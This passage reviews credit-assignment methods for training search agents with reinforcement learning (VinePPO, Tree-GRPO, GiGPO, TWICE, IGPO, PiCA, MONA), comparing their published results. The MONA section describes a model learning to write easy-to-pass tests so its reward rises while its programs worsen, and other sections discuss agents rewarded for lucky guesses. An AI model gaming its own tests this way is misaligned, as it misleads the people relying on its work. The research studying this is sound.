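With the obscure singer, the agent runs the search in 10% of all rollouts but 90% of the successful ones, which again gives 8. A trainer can therefore estimate an action's contribution by learning to predict the agent's earlier actions from the outcome.

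### What counts as the same outcome

The credit each step gets depends on how finely the trainer divides outcomes. A language model's context records every earlier query. If the trainer treats the exact final text as the outcome, every query in the rollout was necessary to produce it, so a query with a 10% probability gets a coefficient of 9 even if it was useless. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such cases their method reduces to the basic policy gradient, which gives each action the full reward that follows it. They recommend using the reward itself as the outcome, or a description of whatever produced the reward.

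They also prove that, with exact coefficients, the average update is the same for any division of outcomes that still determines the reward. If supported and unsupported right answers both earn 1, counting them as different outcomes can make the estimates noisier but can't make training prefer one kind. To favour evidence, a trainer would have to give the two kinds different rewards.

The experiments behind this method used small artificial tasks, such as picking up a key early on to open a door much later. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out that the backward-looking model is hard to learn because its correct predictions change whenever the agent's behaviour does. They also found a weakness that remains even when its predictions are perfect. In one of their tasks, only the first of 50 steps matters, but the agent receives a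 random reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at each step before the last. The original method learned much more slowly than a corrected version because it credits each action with its immediate reward, including the noise. A search agent would receive similar noisy rewards if it were given unreliable bonuses for individual steps, but not if it were rewarded only for its final answer.

### Luck in the world and luck in a guess

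*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small example to separate skill from luck. An agent that acts at random first picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the agent does.

The last action shouldn't get any credit for a win on the luck branch. GRPO would give it the same positive advantage as in a win on the skill branch, because GRPO uses only the final result. The step-level advantage is correctly zero on the luck branch, because the chance of success is 50% whichever action the agent takes. On the skill branch, the right last action raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%.

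The credit for choosing a branch is more debatable. A random agent wins half the time on either branch, so the ordinary advantage of choosing the skill branch is zero. Li, Lee and Bareinboim argue that this choice deserves more credit because it gives the agent a chance to control the outcome. Their method gives it more by averaging the effect of replacing an action over many combinations in which the agent's other actions also change. For a search agent, the equivalent might be choosing a detailed archive that it can't yet read properly. They tested the method only in small classical environments, so it is unclear whether it would work with language models.

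A lucky guess still gets full credit, because it made the difference. Suppose an agent that has found nothing names the right town 2% of the time. Once it has written "McComb, Mississippi", the reward is certain, so that answer has an advantage of 0.98 and a coefficient of 49. The fruitless searches before it get no credit, which is an improvement on GRPO. The credit assignment is accurate, so any objection to rewarding the guess applies to the reward itself.

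### Rerunning the agent from each step

The simplest way to estimate a step's effect is to run the agent several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compare how often it succeeds. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics. At each point between steps, the model writes nine new continuations by default, and the share that reach the right answer estimates its chance of success from there. Every token in a step gets the change in that share over the step as its advantage. The model doesn't train on the extra continuations.

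In search, this would correct the credit in one of the failed rollouts from the fragrance example, where the agent found the birthplace but answered only "McComb". Suppose four of nine continuations succeed before the birthplace query and eight of nine after it. The query would then get +0.44 and the incomplete answer −0.89, whereas GRPO gave both −0.82.

Nine continuations are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. For the search that raises the chance from 85% to 90%, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.16, about three times the effect. These errors are unbiased, so they average out over many rollouts, but they add noise to each update.

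Longer searches need much more compute. A rollout of four actions needs 36 continuations, which take about as much compute as 22 full rollouts because later continuations are shorter. A rollout of 75 steps would need 675 continuations, or about as much compute as 340 full rollouts.

On mathematics problems, each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration with a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third less time on the larger model and two thirds less on the smaller one.

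Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked PPO's critic, the network meant to make these estimates without reruns, against estimates from 256 continuations per point. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. So although PPO can in principle give different steps different credit, it may do so badly. Most steps in the mathematics solutions had little or no effect on the chance of success, which makes the few important ones easy to miss.

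### Comparing branches with the same beginning

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) saves computation by training on the reruns as well. Its method, Tree-GRPO, normally starts with two independent rollouts per question. It then picks two random steps in each rollout and continues from each step to a new answer, which produces two trees of three rollouts each. A branch from a random step takes about half the computation of a full rollout on average, so the six rollouts take about as much as four independent ones.

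With six rollouts split evenly between two trees, each rollout gets the sum of two advantages. One compares it with the other rollouts in its tree, and the other compares it with all six. In an invented example of how this separates the steps, all three rollouts in the first tree begin with the same query, and two of them reach the right answer. All three rollouts in the second tree fail.

| First tree | Compared within the tree | Compared with all six | Sum |
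|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| Right | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Total for the shared query | 0 | +2.12 | +2.12 |

The within-tree advantages cancel out on the shared query, because all three rollouts contain it. (The cancellation is exact only if the rollouts have the same length, since the objective averages over tokens.) The rest of that comparison's effect falls on the steps after the branches separate, where the difference between right and wrong answers must have arisen. The comparison across all six rollouts still rewards the shared query, because its tree did better than the other.

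With a 3-billion-parameter model, average exact match on four multi-hop question sets rose from 31.8% with ordinary GRPO to 36.8% with the tree-based method, on about the same budget. Comparing all six rollouts without the within-tree advantage gave 33.8%, so about two of the five points came from having more rollouts and three from comparing branches within a tree. The gains were 1.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter one.

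Training with the within-tree comparison alone collapsed at two branches per tree, because three rollouts make a very noisy baseline, but it worked at six. For a fixed budget, more branches per tree give better comparisons between steps, but more rollouts share the same beginning, so the agent explores fewer ways to start.

Ji and colleagues report that agents trained this way made 3.0 tool calls per multi-hop question, up from 2.4. That may mean they gave up less often on useful searches. It doesn't show that their answers were better supported, because a branch that reads the answer in a document and one that remembers it both receive a reward of 1, so neither has an advantage over the other.

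### Comparing steps taken from similar states

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) avoids reruns. Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for agents that often return to the same situation, such as a particular web page. It groups steps taken from the same state across a task's ordinary rollouts, compares what followed each one, and adds the resulting step-level advantage to GRPO's usual one.

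Suppose two rollouts both find that the singer is Britney Spears. One then searches for her birthplace and succeeds, while the other searches for her albums and fails. Comparing them credits the birthplace query without any additional rollouts.

Search agents rarely reach exactly the same state, since their contexts contain different queries and passages. The trainer therefore has to compare steps taken from states that are only similar, which is less reliable. If only one of two similar contexts already contained a passage mentioning McComb, that passage might explain the success, but the next query would get the credit. A strict definition of similarity avoids such mistakes but leaves many steps with nothing to compare against.

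### Repeating the same luck

Reruns are noisy partly because the agent makes new random choices after the step in question. An alternative query may fail only because the agent later happened to choose a poor follow-up. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed comparing an action with its alternatives while holding outside factors constant. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to search agents by keeping the later random choices the same.

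A language model can choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. TWICE records the random numbers used in a rollout. It then changes one query, lets the search engine respond, and continues with the original random numbers. The difference between the two final rewards is the credit for the original query. TWICE indexes the numbers by turn, line and position in the line, so a longer query in one version doesn't change which random numbers all later turns use.

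Suppose a query leads to success 55% of the time and its alternative 45% of the time. If their continuations are independent, only the better query succeeds in 30% of pairs and only the worse one in 20%, so two in five of the pairs with different results favour the worse query. If shared random numbers matched the continuations perfectly, the results would differ in only 10% of pairs, always in favour of the better query. Real pairs fall in between, because changing a query also changes the passages the agent reads.

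Surio and colleagues claim that sharing the random numbers cut the rate of credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The principle is sound, and engineers have long used common random numbers to compare simulated systems. But the figures are the researchers' own measurements, published in an unreviewed preprint, so the size of the improvement deserves little weight until someone else reproduces it.

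The method works best with a fixed document library and a search engine that returns the same results each time a query is repeated. Changes in the results don't bias the credit, but they make it noisier, so on the live web the trainer would need to save pages for reuse. When an alternative query returned the same documents as the original, the two rollouts ended in different rewards only 4.1% of the time, so such rewordings make almost no difference to the answer even though they count as separate routes.

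The preprint also reports how many tokens each method generated in training, relative to GRPO.

| Method | What it compares | Extra rollouts | Tokens relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Chances of success before and after a step | Nine partial rollouts per step by default | 3.2 times |
| Tree-GRPO | Branches with the same beginning | None at equal cost: six rollouts for the price of four | 1.0 times |
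| GiGPO | Steps from similar states | None | 1.0 times |
| TWICE | Two queries followed by the same random choices | One partial rollout for each step selected | 1.7 times |

The figure for VinePPO is far below what nine continuations at every step would require, even in a short search, so that comparison presumably used fewer. TWICE saves tokens by choosing which steps to rerun, favouring those that take few tokens to continue from and look likely to change the result.

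### Rewarding a gain in the model's belief

Information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO), from Wang, Dai and colleagues, needs no reruns because it asks the model itself how likely the right answer is. After each turn, the trainer places the reference answer after the text so far and calculates the probability the model gives it. The reward for the turn is the change:

$$r_t = p_t(\text{answer}) - p_{t-1}(\text{answer})$$

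The invented numbers below show two agents that run the same three searches for the fragrance question. One starts with almost no idea of the answer, and the other already remembers it.

| After | Belief, unsure agent | Reward | Belief, agent that remembers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 5% | | 90% | |
| The passage naming Spears | 40% | +0.35 | 93% | +0.03 |
| The passage on her birthplace | 95% | +0.55 | 98% | +0.05 |
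| The passage on McComb's location | 95% | 0 | 98% | 0 |

Both agents end with the same evidence, but the unsure one gets a reward of 0.90 for finding it and the other gets 0.08. An agent that already assigns the correct answer a 90% probability can gain at most 0.10, however good its source. IGPO therefore gives little reward for evidence that confirms an answer the model already rates as likely, just as the counterfactual coefficient was small for the famous singer.

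The rewards add up to the final belief minus the initial one, because the intermediate beliefs cancel. An agent therefore can't earn more by lowering its belief and then raising it again, at least before any discounting or rescaling. An answer given without searching has no gain, so the agent that remembers still earns 0.08 more by searching. This incentive is weakest on questions where memory is most reliable, which is also where the agent is most likely to skip the search.

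A search result can also raise the model's belief in an answer without supporting it. A list of towns in Mississippi might make "McComb" more likely without mentioning Spears. In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object to placing the true answer after an unfinished search, because the model would not normally write such a text and its probabilities there may be misleading.

### Shaping the reward without changing the goal

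IGPO resembles an older technique called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The trainer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how promising it is, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. Without discounting, the additions over a rollout of $T$ steps come to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

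Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. All rollouts of a question start from the same state, so shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

Suppose the potential is 0.2 before any search, 0.5 after the agent identifies Spears, 0.9 after it finds the birthplace, and 0 once it has answered. An agent that follows the evidence gets +0.3 and +0.4 for its searches. Its correct answer then adds 0.1, the reward of 1 minus the 0.9 drop in potential, for a total of 0.8. An agent that answers correctly from memory gets 1 minus 0.2, which is also 0.8. If answering left the potential unchanged, the first agent would get 1.7 and the second 1, and training would favour searching.

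So proper shaping can't make an evidence-led route rank above an equally successful shortcut. It can speed up learning, though, because a useful search is rewarded at once instead of after the final answer. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping is equivalent to giving a learner better initial estimates of how good its actions are. These estimates may also affect which of several equally good policies an agent reaches first, so when training is limited, shaping could steer the agent towards a policy that relies on evidence. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and nothing in the reward would keep the agent on that policy.

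### PiCA's prediction of success

PiCA, short for pivot-based credit assignment, uses the logarithm of the predicted chance of success as its potential. If $f(t)$ is the chance after step $t$, the reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log \frac{f(t)}{f(t-1)}$$

If $f(t-1)$ is the agent's average chance of success before the step, the ratio is one plus the coefficient of Meulemans and colleagues. Raising the chance from 85% to 90% earns 0.06, and raising it from 10% to 90% earns 2.2. The logarithm barely changes small effects but compresses large ones.

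A separate 3-billion-parameter model predicts these chances. To train it, Liu, Niu and colleagues collected about 60,000 rollouts on questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into sub-questions with known answers. A language model marked as "pivot steps" those that produced one of these sub-answers with the matching query. The predictor was trained to forecast whether a rollout would end in the right answer and to show a gain at each pivot step. It could then score rollouts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA without needing sub-answers for each question.

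PiCA doesn't meet the condition for leaving the best policies unchanged. In its idealised form, the predicted chance ends at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The potential therefore ends at zero for right answers but falls without limit for wrong ones, which further penalises them. Every right answer gets the same total, $-\log f(0)$, so this version still doesn't distinguish answers based on evidence from those based on memory.

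The working version departs further from the theory. It keeps rewards between −1 and 1, so large changes no longer cancel exactly, and it adds a growing penalty for each search from the third step on. The predictor may also be less confident in a right answer when the rollout skipped the pivot steps, which would favour rollouts that gather evidence. But the penalty discourages longer searches, and the paper doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

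The method was more accurate than PPO with an outcome reward. Average exact match over seven question sets was 39.6% versus about 34.4% with a 3-billion-parameter agent, and 42.6% versus about 38.0% with a 7-billion-parameter agent. An agent trained with the search penalty but without the predictor's rewards learned to write less and less, and its performance collapsed after about 100 training steps.

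Liu, Niu and colleagues also checked whether the predictor still worked after training had changed the agent, which the audits of C-GRPO and STAMP did not do. On rollouts for 100 questions, the predictor agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 91.6% of labels before training and 90.5% after 100 training steps. The small drop is reassuring, but training could run for 190 steps, and the annotators judged whether steps in the rollouts were pivotal, not whether the final answers were supported.

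### Approval in place of results

All of these methods credit a step according to what follows it, so a step can earn credit for leading to a reward the trainer never meant to give. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead has an overseer judge whether each step looks like a good idea, given its likely consequences. The agent learns to maximise that approval one step at a time, and later results don't change the credit for earlier steps.

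In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which earns a reward if it passes those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the tests when the program passes, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to pass. Its reward goes up while its programs become less reliable. MONA instead rewards the tests according to another language model's rating of their quality, which doesn't depend on whether the program later passes. Training then no longer rewards weak tests, and the model writes correct programs more often, though it earns less of the original reward.

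The overseer could judge a search agent's query before seeing the results. A sensible query would then keep its credit even if it found nothing, and a careless one would gain none for turning up a leaked answer by luck. But the agent could learn only as much about searching as the overseer already understands. If an odd query reliably found good sources, an overseer who disliked it would still mark it down.

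MONA also wouldn't stop an agent from answering from memory. The final answer is a single step, and if any correct answer earns the full reward, a correct answer from memory does too. To prevent this, the overseer would have to withhold approval from answers without support, which is again a change to the reward.

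## Does crediting the route work better than rewarding the result?

Crediting the route could help an agent answer more questions correctly, or support more of its correct answers with evidence. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measured correct answers and sound reasoning separately in mathematics. Feedback on final answers alone was enough to get more of them right, and it took less human labelling than feedback on every step. Giving feedback on the steps, or approximating it, helped produce sound reasoning behind the correct answers.

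The paper's rule of thumb is to reward results when they can be evaluated reliably and completely, and to give feedback on the process otherwise. For search agents, exact match is a fairly reliable test of whether an answer is right. But it is incomplete if users also want evidence, because it gives full reward to an answer recalled from memory.

Most comparisons of search agents report only accuracy, which is a poor guide to how many of the correct answers are supported. With Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), for example, accuracy rose about equally on both models, but the share of correct answers that were supported rose much more on the smaller one.

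### Four methods in one code base

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a controlled comparison of Search-R1, which rewards only the answer, with GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, which also credit steps. They rebuilt the latter three in the same software, trained every agent on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions and allowed up to four search turns. The agents searched a repaired copy of Wikipedia that contained the evidence for all the questions.

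They repeated this with three base models and two formats for writing a search call. Hermes is a structured format that two of the models had already learned. The Search-R1 format puts the query between two markers. The table shows exact match over 4,125 test questions from five sets, with four attempts per question. The last row is a plain average of the five settings.

| Base model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
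|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 format | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 format | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 format | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |
| Average | 44.4% | 44.4% | 38.7% | 42.6% |

The plain answer reward came first in three of the five settings, but two of those wins were by less than a point. In the other two, it trailed the best method by 3.0 and 1.7 points. Search-R1 and GiGPO have the same average over all five settings. Crediting the route therefore didn't consistently help, but the table doesn't show that the plain reward is better.

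IGPO's low average comes mainly from two bad results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that weaker models estimate the probability of the right answer too poorly for IGPO's reward to be useful. On the base model, the IGPO agent searched only once per question.

Each score appears to come from a single training run, and the learning rate varied between methods because some runs would otherwise have collapsed. Zhao and colleagues also retrained the agents with five batch sizes, from 32 to 512 questions, which gives some idea of how stable the rankings are. On Qwen3-8B with Hermes, Search-R1 came first at every batch size.

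On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Search-R1 format, the ranking of the methods changed from one batch size to the next. At 32, the batch size used in the table, Tree-GRPO led and Search-R1 was third. At 64, Search-R1 led with 44.9% and Tree-GRPO was last with 38.3%. With a different batch size, Search-R1 might therefore have won one of the two settings it lost.

Changing the search format moved Search-R1's score on Qwen3-8B by 7.1 points, more than twice the largest gap between Search-R1 and GiGPO in any setting. Researchers who train their own method in one format and copy a baseline from another could easily mistake the effect of the format for better credit assignment.

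The comparison counts against the claim that any finer credit will help, but it leaves out methods that check a rollout against known evidence, such as GCA, C-GRPO and STAMP.

### What step credit did to the searches

Zhao and colleagues also studied how the four Qwen3-8B agents searched on 2,000 questions with listed supporting documents. Wherever a trained agent wrote a query, they had the untrained model write the next query from the same search history instead. Comparing the results separates the trained agent's skill at writing queries from the effect of the search history it had already built up.

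In the table, recall is the share of supporting documents that the queries returned. Repetition is the share of returned documents that had appeared earlier in the search.

| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search turns per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, untrained → trained | 41.7% → 37.2% | 40.0% → 49.6% | 43.6% → 43.1% | 42.6% → 39.8% |
| Repetition, untrained → trained | 7.9% → 4.2% | 7.6% → 10.5% | 36.0% → 40.2% | 8.7% → 26.5% |
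| Exact match | 64.0% | 63.5% | 66.1% | 59.5% |

GiGPO was the only method that clearly improved the queries. It also produced the shortest searches, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to discounting. A step earns less when the reward is further away, so the agent learns to finish quickly. The difference in length looks real, because the GiGPO agent used fewer turns than the Search-R1 agent in all five settings of the main comparison.

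The agent trained with IGPO searched the longest and repeated itself the most. The proposed reason is that when the final answer is wrong, the rewards for information gain dominate the update and encourage more searching. But the untrained model would have repeated itself almost as often at the same points, so the IGPO agent's queries weren't much worse than the untrained model's. It mostly kept searching after it had already seen the relevant documents. The Tree-GRPO agent, however, repeated itself three times as often as the untrained model would have.

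IGPO's long searches may also be specific to this run. With the same base model and the Search-R1 format, the agent trained with IGPO averaged 1.92 turns, fewer than the 2.13 averaged by the agent trained with the plain answer reward.

Short searches have a practical advantage in that they are more likely to finish when the turn limit is lowered. When Zhao and colleagues trained agents with a limit of eight turns and tested them with four, Search-R1 fell from 44.3% to 21.0%, while GiGPO stayed at about 43.4%. The Search-R1 agent had learned to use four turns on average, so it often couldn't finish within the lower limit. Varying the limit during training might prevent this drop.

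These measurements don't give the share of right answers that were supported by evidence. Recall counts the evidence found in all rollouts, including those that ended in a wrong answer. GiGPO's higher recall makes it plausible that its right answers were better supported, but nobody checked whether they were.

### Two scores for one method

Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it beats older ones, but readers can't safely combine their tables into one ranking. In October 2026, Liu et al. and Surio et al. each compared their method with GiGPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the same seven question sets. The last column below leaves out Bamboogle, the smallest set.

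| Source and method | Bamboogle | Average of seven sets | Average without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, answer reward | 28.0% | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, GiGPO | 64.1% | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| Surio and colleagues, answer reward | 33.6% | 37.4% | 38.0% |
| Surio and colleagues, GiGPO | 36.0% | 39.3% | 39.8% |

On the seven-set average, GiGPO scores 4.7 points higher than the answer reward in one paper and 1.9 points higher in the other. Without Bamboogle, it scores 0.5 points lower in the first paper and 1.8 points higher in the second. The averages weight each set equally, so Bamboogle counts for a seventh of each average even though it supplies only 125 of the 51,713 questions in the evaluation by Liu and colleagues.

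The 64.1% for GiGPO probably comes from another source. Liu and colleagues say they ran the untrained model and Search-R1 under the same conditions as their own method, but they don't say this about GiGPO. A single pass over 125 questions also can't produce 64.1%, since 80 right answers would give 64.0% and 81 would give 64.8%. The number could be an average of several runs or come from a different version of the test. Surio and colleagues say that all their methods shared the same data, search engine, reward and number of updates, which implies that they trained GiGPO themselves.

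*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) tests two versions of GiGPO, one that divides advantages by their standard deviation and one that doesn't, on household tasks in a text game and on a simulated shopping site. Neither version was better on every kind of task.

The same problem affects the two new methods. GCA scored 43.1% and TWICE, the method of Surio and colleagues, scored 42.7%, but this gap doesn't establish that GCA is slightly better. Although both papers report an average of 37.4% for the plain answer reward, their results for it differ widely on individual benchmarks, such as 62.7% against 57.6% on TriviaQA. The GCA agents could also use five turns with two searches in each, while the TWICE agents could make four searches in total.

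Each team ruled out one simple explanation for its own gain. TWICE generates more tokens in training than GRPO, but doubling GRPO's rollouts added only 0.7 points, compared with 5.3 for TWICE. GCA used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Search-R1 with the same penalty scored 36.6%, slightly worse than with its original penalty. These controls make the gains over the answer reward more credible, but they don't help rank the two methods against each other.

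### Removing chance routes from the questions

A trainer can also keep the reward unchanged and make the questions harder to answer by chance. Zhao and colleagues started with the 3,321 training questions whose listed evidence was missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. To fix this, they added all 295,331 supporting documents that were missing for the three question collections.

They trained each method on all 9,000 questions, once with the original library and once with the repaired one. They also trained each method without the 3,321 questions, again once with each library. The table shows average exact match, with every agent tested on the repaired library. The middle column gives a range because it covers both libraries.

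| Method | Original library, all questions | Only questions with evidence in the original library | Repaired library, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7% | 45.8–46.1% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 44.1% | 45.8–46.0% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 43.7% | 46.8–47.9% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 44.0–44.9% | 44.6% |

Repairing the library raised scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the repair matters more than the choice of training method. Their conclusion holds for Search-R1 and IGPO, but GiGPO and Tree-GRPO gained less than the 4.9 points separating the best and worst methods on the repaired library.

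The middle column is the most useful for judging the effect of undeserved credit. Dropping the unsound questions left the agents with 37% less training data, yet every method improved by at least 1.4 points. This would be expected if rewards for guesses and remembered answers had been doing harm. But fewer questions also meant fewer training steps, which could also explain the improvement, since Zhao and colleagues found in other experiments that scores often peaked in the first half of training and then declined.

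When tested on the original library, three of the four agents trained on the repaired library still beat their counterparts trained on the original, by 0.9 to 4.1 points, so they had done more than get used to having more documents. But most of the benefit was on questions from the same collections as the training set. On PopQA, where most questions need one fact, Search-R1 gained only 0.2 points.

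The repair also changed which method looked best. Search-R1 ranked first after training with the repaired library but third after training with the original, 0.4 points behind GiGPO. Step credit may partly make up for unsound questions and help less once they are fixed, but a difference of 0.4 points is far too small to establish that.

An agent can also earn reward by guessing on yes-or-no questions. Liu and colleagues retrained their smaller agent without them, which removed about 3% of the training questions. After 100 steps, accuracy on Natural Questions and HotpotQA was about 0.7 points higher, and accuracy on the other sets was roughly the same. This was one short run. Part of the gain may also come from better credit assignment, since their string check can't recognise evidence for a "yes".

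In multiple-choice training, the wrong options determine how often a guess succeeds. Suppose an agent that has found the evidence is right 90% of the time, and an agent that hasn't guesses among the plausible options. If two of the four options are obviously wrong, guesses succeed 50% of the time and the grounding gap is 40 points. If all four are plausible, guesses succeed 25% of the time and the gap is 65 points. In a group of ten rollouts, half of which found the evidence, the total advantage of those five would rise from about 2.2 to 3.3. More plausible wrong options would therefore strengthen the incentive to search by about half without changing the reward.

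Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, build something similar into open-ended questions. The answer to some of their questions is the one thing that satisfies two conditions, such as the university that two people both attended. They accept such a question only if each condition has several possible answers and exactly one answer meets both. An agent that looks up only one of the two people still has to guess among that person's universities.

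### What earns credit, and where it goes

These questions can also test process credit without missing evidence, because the library contains the supporting passages for every step. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 of these questions, with up to four turns per rollout. The plain answer reward was F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference.

They then added credit for retrieval and varied two things separately: which results earn credit, and which part of the rollout receives it. One of their questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's ruler from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent needs to find the ruler, Naratheinkha, then his father, Narathu, then Narathu's dynasty. In one rollout, a search returned the first and third facts but not the link between father and son. The three rules score it differently:

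- Coverage is the share of the needed facts that the agent has retrieved, here two thirds.
- Coverage with dependencies counts a fact only once the agent has retrieved the facts it depends on. Without the link to the father, the dynasty doesn't count, so the score is one third.
- Answer match is 1 as soon as any retrieved document contains the reference answer, whatever else is missing.

The trainer can credit the whole rollout by adding a bonus of up to 0.25 to its reward, which changes the advantage of every token. It can also credit only the query that found the evidence. To do this, it compares what the rollouts for the same question found at the same search step and adjusts the advantage of the tokens in each query. Unlike GCA's correction, this adjustment can turn a penalty into a reward.

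The table shows average F1 and exact match over 3,197 test questions. The plain answer reward scored 51.3% on F1 and 39.2% on exact match.

| What earns credit | F1, whole rollout | F1, query only | Exact match, whole rollout | Exact match, query only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.6% | 54.3% | 41.2% | 42.6% |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Answer match | 52.7% | 53.5% | 41.3% | 41.8% |

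All six combinations beat the plain reward on both measures. This is the best evidence so far that crediting the route can raise accuracy even when the training questions are sound. The stricter coverage rule scored slightly higher than the simple one when the credit went to the whole rollout, but lower when it went only to the query. The simple rule may have done better in that case because it immediately credits a search that finds the third fact before the second, and that fact is still useful.

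Crediting the query looks better than crediting the rollout, except for exact match under the dependency rule. But the two placements differ in how strongly they change the update, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of placement from that of strength. They also used the test sets to guide development, which tends to inflate the final method's scores. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little on a test of this size.

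One experiment shuffled the credit between rollouts of the same question at the same search step to check whether it has to reach the right query. Shuffling lowered F1 by 2.1 points for coverage credit and 3.1 for answer-match credit. Shuffled coverage credit still beat the plain reward by 2.0 points of exact match, more than half of the original 3.4-point gain. Some credits will have stayed in place by chance, and run-to-run variation may account for some of the remaining gain. Even so, accurate credit assignment probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

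Another experiment found that coverage credit helped more when rollouts of a question got different answer scores than when they all got the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Giving the credit only in groups with different scores produced an F1 of 54.0%, almost the full benefit, compared with 52.1% when it was given only in groups with identical scores. Process credit therefore seems to do more than replace a missing answer signal, perhaps by showing which searches contributed.

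### More evidence found, but not better used

Huang and colleagues then compared the coverage-trained agent with the one trained only on answers, using 1,200 new questions. The coverage-trained agent averaged 32.0% coverage, compared with 27.5% for the other. It found all the needed evidence on 167 questions instead of 142, and none of it on 551 instead of 616. It made only slightly more searches, 2.55 per question compared with 2.45.

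When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, the coverage-trained one wasn't consistently more accurate. It had learned to find more evidence but not to use it better. GCA had the same effect on the 3-billion-parameter model.

Huang and colleagues don't report what share of the right answers had support, and higher coverage doesn't by itself mean that this share rose. It should depend on where the credit is placed. Suppose that all five rollouts of a question are right, but only one retrieved the evidence, while the other four answered from memory without searching. A bonus on the whole rollout gives the supported answer an advantage of about +1.8 and the others about −0.4, so training discourages answering from memory. Credit on the query alone has no effect on the four, because they contain no query. Crediting only the query, which did best on accuracy, may therefore do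 less to increase the share of right answers with support.

### Is a final score harder to learn from?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. This weakens the usual argument for process rewards, which is that one score at the end of a long rollout carries too little information.

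The proof relies on standard assumptions about data coverage. Roughly, the training data must include, often enough, the situations a good policy would encounter and the actions it would take. A search agent meets this condition on a question if some of its rollouts reach the decisive page; otherwise, the proof's guarantee does not apply.

A polynomial factor can also be large in practice. A hypothetical factor equal to the square of the number of steps would be 16 for a rollout of four steps and 5,625 for one of 75. So the theorem doesn't rule out process rewards helping greatly in long searches.

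Jia and colleagues conclude that any experimental gap probably comes from the training algorithms rather than a basic lack of information in the outcomes. They also prove that when the trainer has a verifier or can rerun the agent, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This gives some theoretical backing to methods such as VinePPO, which use outcomes alone to estimate the difference each step makes. But both results are about earning the outcome reward, not about whether the agent retrieves support.

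Experiments suggest that crediting the route matters more when a question needs several searches. The table compares gains over the plain answer reward on sets of mostly single-fact questions and on multi-hop sets, for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Measure | Gain on one-fact sets | Gain on multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCA | Exact match | 1.5 points | 8.8 points |
| TWICE | Exact match | 2.9 points | 7.1 points |
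| Coverage credit on the query | F1 | 1.2 points | 4.8 points |

The pattern is consistent, but the results in each row come from the team that developed the method. In an independent comparison that also used mostly multi-hop questions, Zhao and colleagues found no such advantage for GiGPO, IGPO or Tree-GRPO.

Even the multi-hop questions take few steps by the standards of current search agents. Agents averaged between one and three turns per question in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, and about two and a half searches in Huang and colleagues' work. With so few searches, there are few steps to divide credit among. Most of the models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The exception is Liu and colleagues' model, which has 30 billion.

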